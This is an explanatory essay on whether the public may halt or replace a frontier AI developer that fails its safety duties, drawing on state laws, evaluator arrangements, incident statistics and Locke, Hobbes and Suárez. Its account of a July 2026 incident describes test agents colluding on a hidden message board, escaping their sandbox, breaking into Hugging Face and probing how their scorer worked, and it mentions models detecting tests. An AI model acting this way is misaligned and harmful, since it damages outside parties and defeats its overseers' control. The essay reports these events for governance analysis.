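# The public's right to halt or replace a frontier AI developer that fails its safety duties

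## The question and the background it needs

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It owes safety duties to people outside the company. For instance, it must keep a dangerous model inside its test environment and guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it. Often nobody else can perform these duties, because only the company has the models, the records and the staff who know both. The question is whether the public, or the state acting for it, may stop a company that fails in these duties, withdraw support from it or put someone else in charge, and whether the answer changes if doing so would leave people less safe.

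### The July 2026 incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in the previous weekend by a system of AI agents working with no human directing the steps. AI agents are models that pursue a goal by acting through software. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were dealing with.

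The staff had to sift through more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters could not tell a defender's request from an attacker's, so they rejected the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone may download, on their own machines and finished in hours.

The agents were OpenAI's. In its August 26 technical report, the company traces the episode to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was running the test on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. Agents in the sandbox shared access to a package store named Artifactory, from which they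 could install software. Agents used it to leave one another notes, and then exploited flaws in it to reach the open internet.

On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days agents combined such credentials with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's software, ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They got from one compromised server process to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account from the company, which says the agents reached the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this type.

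METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the coordination. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' improvised message board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

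The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to cheat with. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many already had the string of data that counts as proof of success and wrongly reasoned that the scorer would also check how they got it. Securing the answers better would have removed the first motive but not the second. Under either explanation, broken tasks made things worse. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

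OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took Artifactory offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and restarted cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new message board.

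Axios described this as a failure to act on several warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but also points to a rare combination of circumstances. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what it meant. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly similarly concluded that the engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only in July.

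Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. That protected Hugging Face, but agents were still running at OpenAI, and on July 19 some of them gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, which linked the break-in to the incident at OpenAI. OpenAI blocked the test. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work on the family of research models and locked away their weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. No outsider could have taken these last steps. Until OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face did not even know which company's computers the agents were running on.

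### Where the safety duties come from

The most basic source is a general moral duty. People may not expose others to serious danger for their own purposes, and whoever creates a danger must contain it. This duty does not depend on statute, and no company can exempt itself. Schneier had something similar in mind when he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US statute against breaking into computers. He compared the incident with the Morris Worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect, since Robert Morris released his program on purpose and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. That difference matters more for a criminal charge than for the moral duty, which people can breach through carelessness as well as malice.

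A general duty of care leaves many details open, though, such as how strong a sandbox must be and which alert obliges an engineer to stop a test. Legislatures and companies have both tried to specify them.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of models above a set level of computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These companies have disclosure duties, including reporting safety incidents. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. The main one, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, is to write, implement and publish a safety framework for their frontier models. Each large developer writes its own framework, so much of what California requires of it depends on what it has chosen to write.

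New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, and it too requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, expresses the general moral duty in a finding that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The state's attorney general and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will enforce the act, the law firm Davis Polk reports.

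The RAISE Act's penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, a first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier developers. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) writes that state AI statutes generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a system in operation. The EU AI Act imposes more substantive duties. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the broad models on which other companies build products, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The accompanying code of practice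 also covers loss of human control over a model, the kind of risk that the July incident drew attention to.

Legislatures can and do amend these statutes. Before New York's act took effect, the governor negotiated an amendment that cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present level and narrowed the class of large developers. Elected officials made this change in public, though critics may think the result too weak. The companies that owe the duties could lobby for the amendment but had no power to enact it.

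The companies' own frameworks work differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have at each level of risk, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

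The case for the revision is serious. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company can slow only its own work, so one that paused alone might lose years and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. If that is right, the old pledge committed Anthropic to a sacrifice that would have protected nobody. But Anthropic's competitors could make the same argument, and every developer that accepts it has a reason to continue for as long as the others do. The revision also could only withdraw a promise. If proceeding without adequate safeguards would wrongly endanger people, it would do so even if the company had never promised not to proceed.

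In its plans after the July incident, OpenAI says it will use more isolated sandboxes, restrict internet access, tighten control of its weights, and slow the growth of capabilities when safety requires it. These commitments are specific and sensible, but OpenAI can change them unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Halts, withdrawal of support and replacement

A *halt* is an enforced stop to some or all of a developer's training, release or operation of models. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July and its later training pauses were not halts, because the company chose them itself. Hugging Face's action on July 13 was not a halt either, because the company shut the agents out of its own systems and left OpenAI's alone.

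*Withdrawal of support* means refusing to buy from, work for, fund or supply a developer, or to award it public contracts. It requires no authority over the company. A subscriber who cancels or an engineer who resigns is only ending an arrangement they were already free to end, so this is the easiest kind of action to justify. It is also usually the least effective when one person acts alone.

*Replacement* puts new directors, a new operator or a public body in charge of the developer's models and duties. Unlike a halt, it is meant to let the work continue under new control. The state laws were not written with replacement in mind. In both California and New York, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or, in California, at least begun training one. Read literally, these definitions might not count a body that took over a model it had not trained as that model's developer.

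Different people and institutions can take each of these actions. Individuals can withdraw their own support, and groups can do it together, as unions, investors or organised customers. A regulator can halt a developer only where a law gives it the power. A court can issue an injunction, an order that forbids or requires specified conduct, but only if someone with a legal claim asks for one. Legislatures can create any of these powers or set up a public operator, but they are slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, for most laboratories, an outsider can currently "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. They separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find no structure that connects the three.

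### The puzzle in steps

The difficulty arises from claims that look plausible one at a time:

1. A frontier developer owes safety duties to the people its models could endanger.
2. Only the developer can perform those duties, because it alone holds the weights, the records and the staff.
3. The developer fails in them.
4. When a party fails in a duty that protects people from serious danger, those people, or the state acting for them, may enforce it.
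5. Enforcement that removes the developer also removes the only party able to perform the duties.
6. So enforcement leaves the duties unperformed, and the people who were in danger may end up in more of it.

Under step 4 the public has a right, but step 6 implies that using it would defeat its purpose. A developer could accept all these claims, including that it has failed, and still argue that the public should not intervene.

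Almost everyone accepts step 1 in its general form, but people disagree about what the duties are. Step 2 is too strong. Hugging Face defended itself, and did its forensic work with a model that OpenAI had not made. Some duties also require only that the developer not do something, such as train or release a dangerous model, and a halted company meets those by doing nothing. Step 2 is much more plausible for continuing duties such as guarding weights, monitoring use and repairing safeguards, which require action on existing systems. OpenAI's work between July 20 and July 25 was of this kind.

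Step 3 supposes that a developer has failed, but judging that requires a standard and evidence, and the developer holds most of the evidence. METR had unusual access, but OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, kept the right to redact non-public information, and did not let them query the main model, which it said its own researchers could not use either. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they write that while drafting they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. If the public has to rely on investigations like this one, it will often be unsure whether a developer has failed.

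Philosophers disagree about step 4. Some hold that each endangered person has a right to enforce such duties and that the state exercises this right on their behalf. Others hold that only a public authority may coerce anyone. Philosophers also disagree about how serious a failure must be to justify enforcement. The legal position is a separate matter. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

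Step 5 depends on what "removes" means. An order to stop one training run could leave the security staff in place, and new directors might keep everyone who knows how the systems work. Step 5 is also hard to reconcile with step 3. If a developer has stopped performing a duty altogether, the public doesn't lose that performance when the developer is removed. The public has something to lose only where the developer fails in some respects and performs in others. The July record shows such a mixture, since the company whose staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert was also the only one able to lock the model away four weeks later.

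## Which safety duties only the developer can perform

A halt directly enforces duties to refrain, such as the duty not to train a model that the developer cannot contain. The puzzle doesn't arise for these duties, because stopping the company makes it comply with them.

A halt can leave continuing duties unperformed, but it can also remove the need for some of them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse once customers have them. Most of this work matters only while the models are running. The company doesn't have to watch test agents it has stopped running, or monitor the use of a model it has taken offline.

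The duties a halt puts at risk therefore depend on how far it goes. After a complete shutdown, someone must still guard the weights, investigate earlier incidents and warn the people affected. If the order stops only training and existing models stay on sale, someone must also monitor their use and repair their safeguards. The puzzle applies only to duties that outlast the halt and that nobody but the developer can perform.

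### What each continuing duty needs

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven tasks for which "only a frontier model developer could take primary responsibility". They are checking training data for security vulnerabilities, developing and applying methods to align and control models, making models resistant to attacks on their safeguards, monitoring use for illicit requests, informing the public about models and their risks, giving models to government for national security testing, and supplying usage data for economic analysis.

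Ball makes this claim in support of a voluntary scheme. Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. To support this scheme, he needs to show only that developers ought to do the work and need a reason to do it. The phrase "primary responsibility" doesn't settle whether someone else could do the work if the developer failed.

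The last three tasks on his list consist largely of handing over information or models. Only the developer can do that because only the developer has them, and this changes as soon as somebody else gets access. The first four are harder to transfer because they take research, computing power and familiarity with the model. At least some of the knowledge can still leave the company. Ball suggests that developers could share what they learn through a third party, either government or a private body, to avoid breaking antitrust law.

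A caretaker is a person or body that performs a developer's continuing duties during a halt or a change of control. It would need different things for different duties. The times in the table are rough estimates from the 2026 cases, none of which involved a transfer of the work.

| Duty | What it needs | Who else could do it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Control of the machines and passwords that protect them; a record of every copy; security staff | A cloud company that hosts the weights, or a government security agency | Days to isolate known copies; months to run security for a whole company |
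| Monitoring use | Live logs; legal permission to read customers' requests; staff who can interpret alerts | Business customers for their own use; a cloud host for traffic through its service | At once for a customer that keeps its own logs; weeks for a whole service |
| Repairing safeguards | Examples of the failure; computing power; weights and training records if the model itself needs retraining | A specialist firm or a rival developer | Weeks for a filter around the model; perhaps months for retraining |
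| Investigating incidents | Logs; agents' recorded reasoning; computing power; interviews with staff | Outside investigators, or a regulator that employs them | Days for a first account, once they have access |
| Warning those affected | Logs that identify them; no weights | Investigators, a regulator or a cloud host | Hours, once someone has identified them |
| Withdrawing a model | Control of the servers or customer accounts; legal permission or an order | A cloud host or platform | Hours for a model that customers reach online; impossible once the weights are public |

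Warning people is the easiest of these to transfer. The delay in July came from OpenAI not knowing that it had anyone to warn.

The difficulty of repairing a safeguard depends on whether it is a separate filter or part of the model itself. Anthropic repaired the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in June 2026 by training a new classifier, a program that sorts requests and blocks the dangerous ones. According to Perez, the model was fully available again less than three weeks after the government order that had led Anthropic to withdraw it. Another company could build a similar filter without the model's weights if it had examples of the attack and controlled the incoming requests. Retraining the model itself would require the weights, a great deal of computing power and people who know what the earlier training did.

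Business customers can take over part of the monitoring. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that an organisation using a model in its own work should have the final say over what the model does there, because it knows the local rules and contracts and bears the consequences of a mistake. Wang has an interest in that conclusion because he is promoting his own control scheme. But Article 26 of the EU AI Act already requires organisations that use high-risk systems to oversee them, monitor them and keep logs. A hospital or a bank could continue this work while the developer was under a halt, but it would see only its own use. If a criminal spread an attack over fifty accounts, the pattern would show up only in the logs of whoever runs the whole service.

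Much of guarding weights is ordinary security work that a caretaker seems well suited to do, but a caretaker could lock away all the weights it knew about and miss a copy on a researcher's test machine. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models built on users' faces without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied.

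### Technical limits and legal ones

Suppose a developer gave a competent outsider all its files and machines and told its staff to answer every question. Any safety duties the outsider still could not perform are exclusive to the developer for technical reasons. Any other duties that only the developer can now perform are exclusive because of secrecy, property or contract, and a legislature can change that.

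For most items in the table, the barrier to outsiders is legal. Weights, logs and training records are files that other people cannot use because the developer owns them and keeps them private. Customers' privacy terms and employees' confidentiality agreements add further barriers. Anthropic, for example, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. The scan found three incidents, and a fourth came to light later. An outside team with access to the transcripts could have run the same search.

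The remaining technical obstacle to a quick handover is mostly knowledge that staff never wrote down, such as which alerts are usually false or why someone built a test environment in a particular way. A law that opens a company's files can't recover this knowledge. Its importance is easy to overrate, though, since OpenAI's staff had this kind of knowledge in June and still advised letting the test run.

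Developers have a security reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Each additional person who holds the weights, or knows a model's weak points, gives attackers another target. A law that opened everything to many inspectors could make theft more likely. But confidentiality requires only that few people have the information, and they need not all work for the developer. METR (2026) says it protects developers' confidential information by requiring confirmation of new logins, escalating any alert left unresolved for 12 hours, and testing and auditing its security at least once a year. These measures are self-reported, and guarding the weights of a leading model would be much harder than guarding documents about it.

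According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) trusted METR with access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a joint study of the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's updates also list a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI still had to fix them, but the two outsiders had done a substantial part of the work of maintaining that safeguard.

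### What access embedded evaluators have received

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a developer's offices and computer systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to give them access similar to an employee's, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the details were still unsettled. The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, is more definite. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own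 risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs approval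 before it publishes.

METR's terms would let it investigate most incidents at Anthropic, and its staff would already know the systems in an emergency. The terms would not let it monitor misuse by customers, because that requires customer data.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine human control. The team may explain publicly what limited its work.

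The evaluators work under considerable restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and quotes a safety researcher who says that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

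By late November, OpenAI had not given anyone the access that Altman promised. The company told NPR that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable answer for a pilot, but it does not explain why METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI when the staff, skills and kind of model are similar. OpenAI's narrower terms look like a choice rather than a technical limit.

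Employees may also be less willing to help outsiders than the written terms suggest. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe it actually dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this.

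Access does not guarantee good work, either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the METR and Redwood investigators of the July incident had only two days on site at first, and that OpenAI invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time and more people would have helped, and a public authority could pay for both.

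Evaluators also mostly assess safety work instead of doing it. Goodfire comes closest to being an exception. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help debug unwanted behaviour, and their findings go mainly to the company's own staff. thezvi remarks that this resembles contract work. That is a weakness in independent scrutiny, but it is useful evidence about who could take over a developer's duties, because OpenAI expects an outside firm to be able to do some of the work.

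### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Withdrawing a model is the duty with the most evidence behind it. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400.

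The models classified each incident on three main questions: whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled disagreements with a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set, and he decided the hard cases himself. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts only interruptions, so a company that withdrew a product after the harm was complete does not count as having stopped it. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

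| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by an infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud host | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Agencies, courts and infrastructure providers account for more than half of the stops, but this does not show that they could all do the developer's job. When California suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021, Pony.ai still had to take its own cars off the road. The 34 infrastructure cut-offs are better evidence that others can do the developer's job, because the providers carried out those stops themselves.

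Perez also found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents in which nothing stopped a system. In 340 of them, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had a means ready. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126.

The balance in those totals, which suggests that new legal powers would solve most of the problem, reverses for agentic systems. Perez defines these as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. Among them, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. For physical harms, the counts were 13 and 51. The July agents clearly belong in the agentic group, but most of the 30 technical gaps there concerned vehicles and robots. Only six concerned software agents, which is too few to say much about frontier models.

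The coding has limits of its own. The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and about feasibility in 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since "nothing stopped it" is usually the right answer. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. He reports 0.32 for feasibility. He notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, so it is best read together with the raw agreement rate.

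The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because Perez has no agreement figure for it and it depends heavily on one coding rule. He classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance. He says a reader who gave this more weight would class many of the cases as technical. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five, so both models can make the same mistake. The main results held when he kept only the incidents on which the models agreed independently. But the database contains only what people reported, so it may omit cases where a stop prevented any harm.

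The study is also limited to stopping a chatbot. A platform that cuts off a harmful chatbot has shown that it can do so, but it may not know how to secure the weights or repair the model.

### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights, as the maker of GLM-5.2 did, can no longer perform several of the duties in the table. Ball notes that such developers often cannot monitor use, and that they cannot guarantee safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove them, frequently with very little computing power. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. It can publish a repaired version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep their copy.

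A developer that has published its model no longer controls it, so it cannot object to a halt by arguing that only it can control the model. A cloud company that runs the model for customers has a little more control, because it can monitor that service and shut it down, though not the copies on other people's machines. The developer's staff may still know the most about the model's weaknesses, so their advice to defenders would be worth keeping. But the developer's most important duty was not to publish a dangerous model, and a halt can enforce that duty only before publication.

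Open release can still be justified. Hugging Face relied on an open model for its investigation in July. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change.

Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publication, because the developer can no longer monitor the stolen copy, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. A halted developer could later complete a delayed investigation or repair, but neither it nor a caretaker could undo a theft that happened while the weights were unguarded.

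## Where a public right to act could come from

Step 4 of the puzzle was the claim that the public has a right to enforce safety duties. Philosophers have given several reasons for believing in such a right, but most were writing about kings and parliaments. A good argument for removing a king may not justify acting against a company.

Acting against a company is in one respect easier to justify than revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* defines a revolution as an attempt to destroy a government and replace it by means outside the constitution. Many opponents of revolution have feared the violent anarchy that could follow. A company claims no general obedience from the public, and when a regulator halts one, the courts and the police keep working. Even Kant, who rejected all revolution because it abolishes the legal order, could have accepted a regulator lawfully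 halting a company. But the company's owners, staff and customers have rights against the state. Private people also have less excuse for acting against the company themselves when a working state could do it for them.

### Power held in trust

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), defended revolution by treating government as a trust:

1. People give a government power for a purpose, which is to preserve their lives, liberty and property.
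2. Whoever holds power for a purpose may use it only for that purpose.
3. A government that manifestly neglects or opposes the purpose forfeits the power.
4. The power then returns to the community, which may place it in new hands.

Locke compares this to private life, where someone who appoints a trustee may judge the trustee's work and dismiss him.

The argument fails against a frontier developer because the public never gave the company its power. Investors supplied the money and employees did the work, so on Locke's own comparison the owners who appointed the managers are entitled to dismiss them. The *Vindiciae contra Tyrannos*, a sixteenth-century defence of resistance, describes kingship as "a charge, office, and procuration" in its chapter *Whether the king be the usufructor of the kingdom?* On that view a king manages the kingdom for others and does not own it, whereas shareholders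 own their company.

Some developers nevertheless exercise power that came from the public. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, point out that algorithmic systems now allocate welfare and process immigration claims. They draw on early Protestant political thought to argue that the people must authorise such power through representative institutions and may refuse it. This argument applies where an agency has handed a decision to a model, since the agency can take the decision back, but not to a developer's test environment or stored weights, which were never an agency's to delegate.

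California's statute comes closer to a trust, because it lets each large developer write its own safety framework. If a company abuses that freedom, the legislature may take back the job of writing the rules, but that abuse alone doesn't give it the right to take over the company.

Locke's argument applies more naturally to a state that fails to control a developer than to the developer itself. In his chapter *Of the Dissolution of Government*, he argues that a government dissolves when its chief executive abandons his charge and nobody can enforce the existing laws. Weak enforcement of one AI statute falls far short of that. Citizens who think their government neglects AI risk can press that complaint against it at elections. Locke also holds that people may act to prevent tyranny before it is complete, because a right that begins when it is too late is useless. The same reasoning applies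 to companies whose mistakes nobody could reverse.

### Protection and obedience

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people submit to a sovereign for protection. They cannot give up the right to protect themselves when nobody else can, so their duty to obey lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign protects them.

A legislature can end a frontier developer's freedom to train models, because it is a freedom that people have where the law is silent. Hobbes lists buying, selling and making contracts among such freedoms, and his example of a legislature ending one is an English statute that took away landowners' old liberty to retake their land by force. A developer's failure to keep people safe doesn't release anyone from a duty to obey it, since nobody had that duty and customers could already leave.

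Hobbes also argues that if a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for their safety, the grant is void unless he openly gives up sovereignty itself. A law that promised developers permanent freedom from interference, whatever their models did, would be such a grant. A law that set low fines would not be, because the legislature could still raise them. Modern constitutions may protect promises that Hobbes would have set aside, so his argument shows at most that keeping such a promise would be wrong.

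### Defence against an imposed danger

A third argument doesn't depend on anyone having given the developer power:

1. People may defend themselves and one another against someone who exposes them to serious danger without justification.
2. They may do only what the defence requires.
3. A developer that runs or stores dangerous models without adequate safeguards exposes people to such a danger.
4. So people may stop the developer, as far as their defence requires.

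In *A Defense of the Catholic and Apostolic Faith*, the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez separates defence from punishment. Only a superior or the whole community may punish, so a private person who kills a tyrant for his crimes usurps that power. But someone whom the king is trying to kill may ordinarily fight back, even if the king dies. A subject may not, however, kill the king to keep his own goods, since the king can return them or pay for them later.

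Locke makes a similar distinction with two thieves. A traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, even if the purse holds less than a shilling, because no court can restore a life. He may not hurt a man who refuses to return a hundred pounds he was given to hold, because a court can order repayment. The amount at stake matters less than whether the law has time to act and can repair the loss. By that standard, a developer that files a safety report late is closer to the man who keeps the hundred pounds, while one that leaves dangerous weights unguarded is closer to the highwayman, since no court can recall every stolen copy.

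The highwayman means harm, while a developer may only be careless. That difference is not fatal to the argument, since a passenger may grab the wheel from a driver who has fallen asleep. Probability is more troublesome. Every driver and every chemical plant imposes some risk, and nobody thinks that any risk at all justifies force. Suppose a security lapse gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is

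10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

although no individual faces more than a tiny risk. If small risks add up, the lapse is grave. If what matters is how much each person can complain of, it is minor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar dispute about revolution, in which the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that many lesser wrongs can together outweigh fewer graver ones. Safety regulation generally adds small risks together. Limits on air pollution would make little sense otherwise.

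The argument from defence applies to a company better than the earlier arguments do, but it is narrow. The right to defence ends when the danger ends, and it doesn't entitle the public to keep the developer's models or profits. It supports replacing the developer only when someone must guard the weights and the developer won't.

Suárez adds an exception for cases where the king's death would throw the state into confusion. Love of country then obliges the victim to hold back, even if he dies as a result. Suárez calls this a duty of charity, so the victim keeps his right of defence but ought not to use it. The developer in the puzzle can make the same argument.

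### Uncontrolled power over others

Republicanism, in political philosophy, understands freedom as not living at somebody else's mercy. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes the modern version from Philip Pettit. In this version, no one should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and control requires that the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override decisions.

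A master is a private person, so the argument applies to companies as well as to kings. A developer often decides alone how strong its sandbox must be or whether to publish a model's weights, and the people a mistake could hurt cannot contest the decision. On the republican view, this is wrong even if the developer has never made a mistake.

That is also why the argument gives only limited support to a halt. It justifies a standing power to inspect, object and appeal, whether or not the developer has failed, but it justifies stopping the company only if the company evades that control. The argument also applies better to deliberate choices than to accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had lost control of them, so it was hardly exercising power over Hugging Face. But its staff had chosen to run the test with some safeguards switched off, and Hugging Face had no chance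 to object.

Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Across the six, the republican requirement of non-domination comes under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system. In sentencing, defendants cannot inspect a proprietary program that may affect their punishment, and Rost thinks ordinary rights of disclosure and challenge would solve most of this problem. Disclosure may help less with frontier models, because some of them detect tests and change their behaviour. The ratings are Rost's own judgement, and Rost accepts that the effect of more capable systems cannot be separated from that of weaker institutions with only six cases.

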